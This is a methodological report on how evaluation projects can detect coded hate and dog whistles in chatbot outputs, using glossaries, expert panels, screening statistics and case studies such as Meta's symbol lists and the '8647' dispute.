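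The systems' agreement with the majority of these annotators ranged from a kappa of −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance agreement. Agreement was lowest for the n-word, where nearly every system scored below zero. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a system that labeled every post as reclaimed would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's Omni-Moderation were more accurate than that, and only with definitions in the prompt. WildGuard, a tool designed to screen requests to chatbots, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful.

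Six of the eight systems could take definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use as input. With the definitions, four of the six became better at identifying reclaimed uses and two became worse. The models that explained their decisions repeated words from the definitions whichever label they chose, so a correct quotation from a glossary in a judge's written reason doesn't show that the judge applied it.

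Chance and Chang conclude that definitions can't supply the judgement such cases need, but their design leaves some room for doubt. The annotators had to assume that the writer belonged to the community in question, while the models' basic prompt didn't mention this. The longer prompt added both this assumption and the definitions. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from missing information about the writer, and some of the improvement from supplying it. Graders of chatbot conversations often won't know who the user is either, so they should be able to answer "can't tell" instead of guessing.

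### Phrases whose listing is disputed

Some entries are ordinary political vocabulary, and whether they belong in a glossary is politically disputed. The entry for "sex-based rights" takes its explanation from a blogger who calls the phrase a deniable code word for bigotry. Many people who use the phrase reject that. They say they mean it literally, for instance that women's refuges and sports should be for one sex only, and that they argue for this openly. In their view, the entry presents one side's opinion as a definition.

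The case for listing such phrases is that their respectable meanings make dog whistles deniable. Mendelsohn and colleagues found that speeches in Congress containing racial dog whistles became more common after the Supreme Court ordered schools to desegregate in 1954. This fits historians' accounts of politicians who replaced open racism with coded appeals. A glossary without any ordinary political phrases would miss these appeals. But the researchers counted every use of terms such as "property rights", coded or not, so their figures can't show how many speakers intended the hidden message.

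"From the river to the sea" has caused a similar dispute. Some people hear a call to destroy Israel and others a call for Palestinian freedom. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Posts That Include From the River to the Sea* (2024) describes how users asked Meta to remove posts containing it, saying the phrase broke the company's rules on hate speech, incitement and dangerous organisations. Meta kept the posts up, and the Oversight Board upheld that decision.

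A grading project can mark an entry as disputed without settling these arguments, give both readings, and tell graders to flag an output only if something else in it attacks or demeans people. Graders will miss some deliberate dog whistles this way, but the alternative is to penalise a model for stating one side of a public debate. The project can also report its harm rate with and without the flags that depend on disputed entries, so readers can see how much difference they make.

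### Symbols on Instagram and the case for a public list

Social media companies have to make the same choice between matching and context at a much larger scale. The Oversight Board's *Symbols Adopted by Dangerous Organizations* (2025) shows how Meta does it. The company sorts symbols associated with its most serious category of banned groups and ideologies into three lists:

- A very short list covers notorious symbols, which reviewers treat as violations in themselves.
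- A much longer list covers symbols that appear mostly in hateful contexts. Reviewers remove these too, unless an exception such as political discussion applies.
- Another very short list covers symbols with common innocent uses. Meta removes these only if specialist staff find that the context is hateful.

The Board examined this system using three Instagram posts, two of which contained the Odal rune, a letter from an old alphabet. The Nazis adopted the rune, and Meta lists it as a symbol that also has innocent uses. In one post, a woman wore a swastika on an iron cross and a shirt with a rifle and the slogan "Defend Europe". The Board agreed that Meta should remove the post because the signs together glorified white supremacy, even if no single one did. In the other, an artist offered prints of the rune wrapped around a sword, with a neutral account of the rune's history. The Board agreed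 that the post could stay up.

The members disagreed about the remaining post. It showed a kolovrat, a type of swastika that both neo-Nazis and some neo-pagans use, with the words "Slavic Army" and a caption about pride in being Slavic. The majority thought it glorified white nationalism. A minority rejected any automatic link between Slavic pride and white nationalism, and thought removing the post was unnecessary.

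The kolovrat is on the longer list, which Meta is supposed to enforce routinely, but the post stayed up from April 2016 until Meta chose the case for the Board in 2024. Listing a symbol evidently doesn't ensure that anyone will find it. Meta also told the Board it had never completed a systematic audit of either of its short lists. The Board recommended regular audits and a system to detect sudden increases in wrongful removals, both of which would suit a grader's glossary too.

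It is harder to decide whether such lists should be public. The Board had previously urged Meta to publish its list of the most dangerous organisations and people. Meta refused, arguing that publication could help bad actors get around enforcement and could put its employees at risk. The Board is concerned that users can't tell which symbols they may share. In the 2025 decision, it made a more modest request that Meta publicly explain how it chooses symbols and enforces the rules on them.

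In *Symbols Adopted By Dangerous Organizations* (2025), Meta fully accepted only one of the Board's four recommendations, which was to explain publicly what it counts as a "reference" to a banned group or ideology. It said it was assessing whether the other three were feasible. Just Security's *Vague by Design?* criticises Meta's secrecy because someone who shares a historical photograph with a kolovrat in the background could lose the post without any warning in the published rules. It also faults the Board for doing too little about extremists who use coded language to avoid moderation, the problem Meta gives as its reason for secrecy.

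A grading project gains little by keeping well-known codes secret, since anyone can already read about 88 on the ADL's website. Publishing those entries would let people who use a term innocently point out what the glossary has missed. But publishing newly discovered codes might prompt their users to switch to others, and the entries could end up in the training data of the judges the project wants to test. The project could hold new entries back for a fixed period, while publishing its criteria for adding them and letting outside reviewers inspect the full list.

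## Recruiting and running an expert panel

A glossary lets an ordinary grader recognise a code such as 88, but somebody has to write the entries, judge doubtful cases and notice codes missing from it. A project can give this work to a panel of domain experts. No expert knows every code, so the project first has to find people who know the ones that matter for its model.

### Who counts as an expert

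Four kinds of people are useful, and they tend to miss different things:

| Kind of expert | Likely to know | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the targeted group | The prejudice behind a phrase, and how it affects people | Codes that the in-group uses only among itself |
| Former members of the in-group | What insiders meant by a code and how they used it | Codes newer than their departure |
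| Local community workers | Names, places and current conflicts | Codes from other places or from online groups |
| Scholars and monitoring organisations | Origins and documented uses | Recent or local codes that nobody has written about |

Members of a targeted group do not necessarily know all the codes used against them. A Jewish expert may recognise the old accusation behind "dual citizens" without having seen 88 used as a code. Former insiders' knowledge goes out of date. Someone who left a racist forum in 2018 would not have learned "jogger" there, because racists only began using it as a code in 2020.

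Community workers can see things that scholars and monitoring organisations don't. Frey, Patton and colleagues (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion*, point to violence prevention workers, who know a lot about how young people taunt each other and boast about violence on social media. Those other two groups can usually support an interpretation with a source, but they tend to learn about a code late.

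A panel also needs people who know the innocent uses of the codes. Specialists in extremism see neo-Nazi uses of 88 all day at work and may overestimate how common they are. A radio operator, or a Chinese speaker who signs off messages with 88, could quickly correct this.

Children are the experts on their own slang, but grading could expose them to harmful outputs. A project could ask young people, with their parents' consent, to explain the expressions without showing them the outputs, and leave the grading to adults.

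### How the Chicago project used its experts

The research group that compared students' and experts' labels for tweets from Chicago had already developed a procedure for working with experts. Its description of that procedure is the most detailed published account of how to run an expert panel, though the panel had only two members.

The researchers recruited through a community organisation that runs violence prevention programmes across the city. Its executive director, a social worker, chose two young men, one Black and one Latino, who had been involved in gangs and were willing to take part. Both had recently completed a violence prevention programme. Columbia University hired them and gave them tablets, and a social worker with eight years' experience in youth development trained them.

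Training the two men was unexpectedly difficult because they didn't think of what they knew as expertise. They couldn't tell which parts of it were common knowledge and often left out the most important ones. The researchers had them interpret tweets alongside people who knew nothing about the subject, which showed them what outsiders miss. The two men then practised on a test set. Other panels will probably have the same difficulty, because someone who has known a code for years may not think it worth explaining.

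The experts then interpreted 185 tweets. They explained what each tweet meant, how it used emojis and hashtags, and which offline events it referred to, rather than choosing from a list of labels. In one tweet, the writer used a dead man's name for marijuana. The experts explained that the man belonged to a rival gang, that the writer had allegedly killed him, and that smoking "him" was a way to insult the gang and boast. In the same tweet, the writer mourned a friend whom the police had shot. A form that allowed only one label, such as "aggressive" or "grieving", would have missed part of the tweet's meaning.

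The experts also prevented false alarms. One tweet looked like a denial of involvement in a killing, but they recognised it as a line from a song by the Chicago rapper Lil Durk. Frey and colleagues say that without such knowledge they would have wrongly labelled many tweets as aggressive. The researchers drew 26 themes from the experts' explanations and later reduced them to aggression, loss and "other".

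Next came the graduate students in social work who would do most of the labelling. They trained much as the students in the later comparison did, partly on the experts' interpretations. For each post, a student followed these steps:

1. Write down a first interpretation without looking at any context.
2. Study the words, emojis and hashtags, and look up anything unfamiliar.
3. Look at who wrote the post, whom they talk to, what events they may be referring to, and how other people responded.
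4. Compare the first interpretation with the new one and give the evidence for any change.

The first step is easy to skip but valuable, because it records what the student would have missed. A grading project could use the same kind of record to see which codes its raters don't know.

After the training, each student interpreted 100 tweets a week, and each tweet went to two students. When they disagreed, a domain expert or a specialist from the research group decided. A domain expert would pick the more accurate of the two interpretations.

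The experts did less once their explanations stopped adding much that was new, but they still answered the students' questions and labelled a random sample of posts. They were still needed because conflicts between gangs kept changing, and so did the meaning of references to those conflicts.

The students learned to go beyond the examples. One worked out the meaning of a tweet that no expert had interpreted, in which emojis replaced several words. The student knew from earlier explanations that a clapping emoji could mean shooting and that "lacking" meant being caught unprepared.

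However, if two students both miss a code, they will agree with each other, and the tweet won't go to an expert as a dispute. Only the random sample could catch such tweets. When an expert picks between two interpretations, both may be wrong, so a panel's form should include "neither".

Frey and colleagues acknowledge that two people can't represent a whole community, and their two experts had different relationships to the local gangs. The researchers were considering focus groups for later work. Group discussion could bring out more of what people know, but a confident member could sway the rest, so it seems better to have experts write down their own readings before the discussion.

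### Crowd workers first, or experts first?

In Chicago, the experts gave their explanations first, and these guided the rest of the work. *Latent Hatred* (2021), by Mai ElSherief and colleagues, started with crowd workers, who sorted tweets from American hate groups and their followers into explicit hate, implicit hate and no hate. Experts then divided the implicit tweets into six types, including irony and stereotypes.

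Having crowd workers label the tweets first is cheaper, because the experts don't have to read thousands of harmless ones. It works well for building a collection of implicit hate, which was the purpose. But it is a poor way to measure how much coded harm exists, because the experts never see the coded tweets that crowd workers label "no hate".

Experts sometimes flag less than other people. In Zeerak Waseem's *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (2016), crowd workers were more likely to call a tweet hate speech than the experts, who were feminist and anti-racism activists. In Chicago, by contrast, the experts marked far more tweets as aggressive than the students did.

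Both results make sense if outsiders react mainly to a post's surface wording, as the Chicago students seem to have done. Outsiders would then flag rude posts too readily and miss hidden threats. A project should therefore expect a good panel to remove flags as well as add them.

Waseem also found that classifiers trained on the activists' labels performed better. This may only mean that the activists were more consistent, since consistent labels are easier to learn whether or not they are right.

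These studies predate the wide use of chatbots and concern social media posts. Panels that examine AI outputs have mostly done other work, such as red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model fail. In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority brought together specialists from nine Asian countries to red team four language models for cultural stereotypes. Red teamers can discover that a model will write a coded insult in Thai or Tamil, but because they seek out failures, their results can't show how often ordinary users would see one.

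Experts can also prepare material for a model judge instead of grading every output themselves, as the professionals did for PRBench. The judge could apply a panel's glossary entries to any number of outputs.

### Sending the right outputs to the panel

Experts' time is scarce, so most projects will need a screen, such as a model judge or a word list, to decide what they read. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 outputs contain coded harm. The screen catches 60 of them and also sends the experts 495 harmless outputs, which is 5% of the harmless total. The experts recognise 90% of the coded harm they see:

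| | Outputs read | Coded outputs among them | Confirmed by experts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chosen by the screen | 555 | 60 | 54 |
| Chosen at random | 555 | about 5.6 | about 5 |

The screen makes the experts' reading about eleven times as productive, even though nearly nine out of ten outputs it sends them are harmless.

It also leaves 40 coded outputs among the 9,445 that no expert reads. These are unlikely to be random, because a screen catches outputs that resemble known codes. If the project adds the experts' findings to its glossary and uses the glossary to improve the screen, it will get better at finding familiar codes but may never find the others.

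Some random review therefore has to continue, because it can reveal new codes that the screen misses. If the experts also read 300 of the 9,445 outputs at random, they will find about one coded output on average, and about a third of the time they will find none. Suppose a new code then doubles the number of coded outputs to 200, and the screen catches none of the new ones. The experts will still confirm 54 outputs from the screen, the same number as before, but the expected number in the random sample will rise from about one to four. Without the new code, a random sample would contain four or more coded outputs only about 3% of the time.

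If the experts can read only 555 outputs in total, replacing 100 screened outputs with random ones would reduce the number of confirmed cases by about 10. The loss would be smaller if the screen ranked outputs by how suspicious they are and the project dropped the lowest-ranked ones.

The experts shouldn't know which outputs the screen flagged. An expert who knows that an output was flagged will look harder for something wrong with it, and may mistake a message between radio operators for neo-Nazi code. Mixing the flagged outputs with the random ones, without labels, reduces this problem.

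### When experts disagree

Experts often disagree, as the two in the later Chicago study did. Frey and colleagues expected conflicting interpretations and considered them useful, because the experts had different experiences.

When experts disagree about a grade, the reason matters more than the vote. If one expert recognises a song lyric and the other doesn't, the second will probably change the grade after seeing the first's explanation, which a majority vote could discard. If the experts agree about what an output means but not about whether the rules cover it, the person who wrote the rules should decide.

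Each expert can first work alone to write an interpretation and a grade, then read the others' interpretations and grade again. The project should keep both sets of grades. If the experts still disagree after the second round, they probably have different views about the output itself, and more information about the code may not help.

### The dispute over "8647"

For example, a glossary can't settle the disagreement over what "86 47" meant in a post by James Comey, the former FBI director. In May 2025, he posted a photograph of seashells that spelled out the number, with the caption "Cool shell formation on my beach walk" (Roberts, 2026, *Comey Tries to 86 the Seashells Case*). Donald Trump is the 47th president, and "86" is slang for getting rid of something or someone.

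Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem and other officials said that Comey was calling for Trump's assassination. Fortune (2025) compared this with Merriam-Webster's definition of "86", which is "to throw out" or "to get rid of". The dictionary's editors have also noted a newer sense, "to kill", but they don't include it in the definition because it is recent and rare.

In April 2026, a grand jury indicted Comey on two felony charges. According to the indictment, quoted in OPB's *Grand jury indicts former FBI director James Comey for a second time* (2026), "a reasonable recipient who is familiar with the circumstances" would interpret his post as a serious threat. That standard is close to asking how an informed grader would read it. But informed people disagree. Nearly everyone in the dispute can decode the number in the post as "get rid of Trump", but they differ about whether that means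 voting him out, impeaching him or killing him.

Comey's lawyers call the number a political slogan and argue, according to PBS, that it appears on thousands of items for sale online and regularly at protests. Prosecutors replied in August that "there is no serious dispute" that people could understand the post as a threat (Tucker, 2026, *'No serious dispute' that Comey's seashell post could be read as a Trump threat*). They also questioned Comey's account of finding the shells.

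The two arguments partly address different questions. Some people could read a post as a threat even if most would read it as a slogan. A grading project faces the same choice when it writes its questions. If it asks experts whether an output could have a violent meaning, they will say yes to many harmless outputs. It should ask them which meaning is most likely in this context and how sure they are.

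In a related case, protesters near a courthouse in Washington flew an "8647" flag at a demonstration calling for Trump's impeachment and removal. On June 1, 2026, the federal judge Randolph Moss temporarily barred the government from removing the flag. AEI, a think tank, quotes Moss's finding of "no evidence" in the record that the flag was a true threat, the legal term for a threat that free speech law doesn't protect. At a demonstration for impeachment, "get rid of" has an obvious peaceful meaning. Comey's photograph of seashells gives less context, and Moss's ruling doesn't decide his case.

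That case has no outcome yet. In September, the judge moved Comey's arraignment to January 2027 and the trial to February (Weston, 2026, *Federal case against former FBI Director James Comey in New Bern delayed*). Comey's requests to dismiss the charges were still undecided, according to *Judge punts James Comey trial to 2027 with 'true threat' challenge* (Raw Story, 2026). In late October, Roberts thought the case might well go to trial.

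Even a verdict in Comey's case wouldn't give graders a correct label, because they have to judge what a chatbot's output would mean to its readers. An acquittal could mean that the prosecution failed to prove what Comey intended, and a conviction would concern one post by one man. Good polling on how Americans read the number would be more useful, but it is hard to find, so a project would have to show its own raters the number in several contexts and ask how they read it.

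### When to record a split

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for slogans for an impeachment rally, and the model suggests "8647". The request supports the peaceful reading, so a panel could reasonably pass the output. If the model put the same number under a picture of the president in a rifle's sights, the panel could reasonably flag it. But if a user asks for "something edgy about the president" and gets only the number, well-informed experts may persistently disagree.

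In that last case, the project should record the split. Forcing a label would hide the disagreement and make the result depend on who is on the panel. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of Trump's supporters and 20% of his opponents read the bare number as a threat. A panel of three supporters and two opponents would call it a threat by majority vote 65% of the time. Replacing one supporter with an opponent would lower that to 35%, reversing the likely verdict even though the output and the experts' knowledge are the same.

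A split verdict is appropriate only when the experts know the relevant facts, have read each other's reasons and still disagree. Otherwise, the panel can use a split to avoid looking things up. One expert's doubts about the hiking note shouldn't make it a contested case when the user asked for a sign-off that a "European heritage" group would recognise.

When the panel is split on some outputs in an evaluation, the project can report the harm rate as a range. If the panel finds 30 clearly harmful outputs in 1,000 and splits on another 8, the harm rate is between 3.0% and 3.8%.

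Training needs more caution, and it is safer to leave contested pairs out of the training data until someone decides on a policy for them. Even if the reward model learns from the experts' votes that the matter is uncertain, a narrow majority on a small panel can almost ban the slogan. If four out of six experts prefer a response without the number, the formula from the section on training gives the response with the number a reward that is lower by log(4/2), or 0.69. At β = 0.1, ideal training would then cut that response's odds by a factor of about 1,000.

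### Political balance and conflicts of interest

A panel needs political balance to grade "8647" or "sex-based rights", but hardly needs it for 88, because neo-Nazis and their opponents agree on what that code means. An expert from one side can't simply speak for the other, given how poorly the political camps predicted each other's reactions in the study by Weerasooriya and colleagues.

A balanced panel needs people who can explain how a phrase's ordinary users understand it and who will accept evidence that others use it as a code. It doesn't need to include everyone with an opinion. For example, a neo-Nazi's claim that 88 is just a number deserves no weight if the evidence shows otherwise.

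Some experts have a stake in the result. The ADL knows antisemitic codes well, but it also publishes a ranking of AI models. If it advised one of the companies it ranks, readers of the ranking would want to know. An expert paid by an AI company may hesitate to report that the company's model is worse than rival models. The officials who called Comey's post a threat to Trump work for Trump, and Comey is a critic whom Trump fired in 2017, so neither side would be a neutral grader of the number.

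A project can limit these problems by publishing who sat on the panel and who paid them, and by paying panelists the same whatever they find. Someone who didn't write the glossary should also help check whether graders apply it correctly, since its writers are unlikely to notice their own mistakes.

Experts from a community may worry about what happens to their explanations. Frey and colleagues shared their data and methods with violence prevention organisations but not with the police, because they feared that police use would lead to more arrests of young people of colour. They also thought that cooperating with the police would destroy the trust that the community organisations depend on. A company that asks former gang members or extremists to decode language should decide who will see their answers before it hires them.

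### Cost and distress

Suppose two experts read each output, each needs three minutes to read it and write a reason, and each earns $60 an hour. The 555 outputs from the screen would take about 56 hours and cost $3,330, or $62 per confirmed case. Choosing 555 outputs at random would cost the same but find only about 5 cases, at roughly $670 each. Reading all 10,000 outputs would take 1,000 hours and cost $60,000.

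These figures leave out recruitment and training, which can take longer than the reading when experts are new to the work. They also leave out the value of reusing explanations. Once an expert has explained a code, ordinary graders can apply the explanation to thousands of outputs, so a project with little money should spend it first on codes nobody has explained yet.

The work can also harm the people who do it. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the job had damaged their mental health. Domain experts may be at greater risk, because the material can be about them. The two men in Chicago were rebuilding their lives after leaving gangs, and they were asked to read posts that mocked or mourned people killed near their homes.

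Experts should be able to stop or skip an output without losing pay, and should have access to counselling. Shorter sessions also help, as does dividing outputs that abuse one group among several experts, so that experts from that group don't have to read them all. As with a model judge's refusals, the project must record skipped outputs separately, or the most upsetting ones could end up graded as the least harmful.

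### Did the panel improve the grades?

Agreement between the ordinary graders and the panel, on its own, is weak evidence that the panel was worth the money, because the panel trained the graders. If the experts wrongly believe that some phrase is a code, the graders will learn the mistake and agreement will rise.

The Chicago project shows how hard it is to get good evidence. Its researchers used the experts' explanations to build a program that labels the parts of speech in tweets. The program was right 89.8% of the time, compared with 81.5% for an existing one. But the existing program wasn't designed for these tweets, so a new one built for them might have achieved much of the same gain without the experts. Better grammatical labelling also doesn't show that anyone got better at recognising threats. In the group's later comparison, students who had learned from experts' knowledge still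 marked far fewer tweets as aggressive than the experts did.

A fairer test would train half of the graders, chosen at random, and leave the other half until later. Both halves would grade the same 100 coded outputs and their 100 innocent partners, before and after the training. Experts who had no part in the training would write the answer key. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

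| Outputs flagged | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Coded, trained graders | 20 | 55 |
| Coded, untrained graders | 20 | 28 |
| Innocent, trained graders | 4 | 8 |
| Innocent, untrained graders | 4 | 5 |

The trained graders flag 35 more coded outputs than before, but the untrained graders also flag 8 more, perhaps because one of the codes was in the news. The other 27 are attributable to the panel. The panel also seems to have caused about 3 extra false alarms per 100 innocent outputs, which could be a serious problem if innocent uses are a hundred times as common as coded ones.

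The test outputs should include some codes that the training didn't cover. If the graders improve only on the codes they studied, the project will need the panel again for every new code. If they also start to ask about numbers and phrases they don't recognise, the panel can spend more of its time answering those questions.
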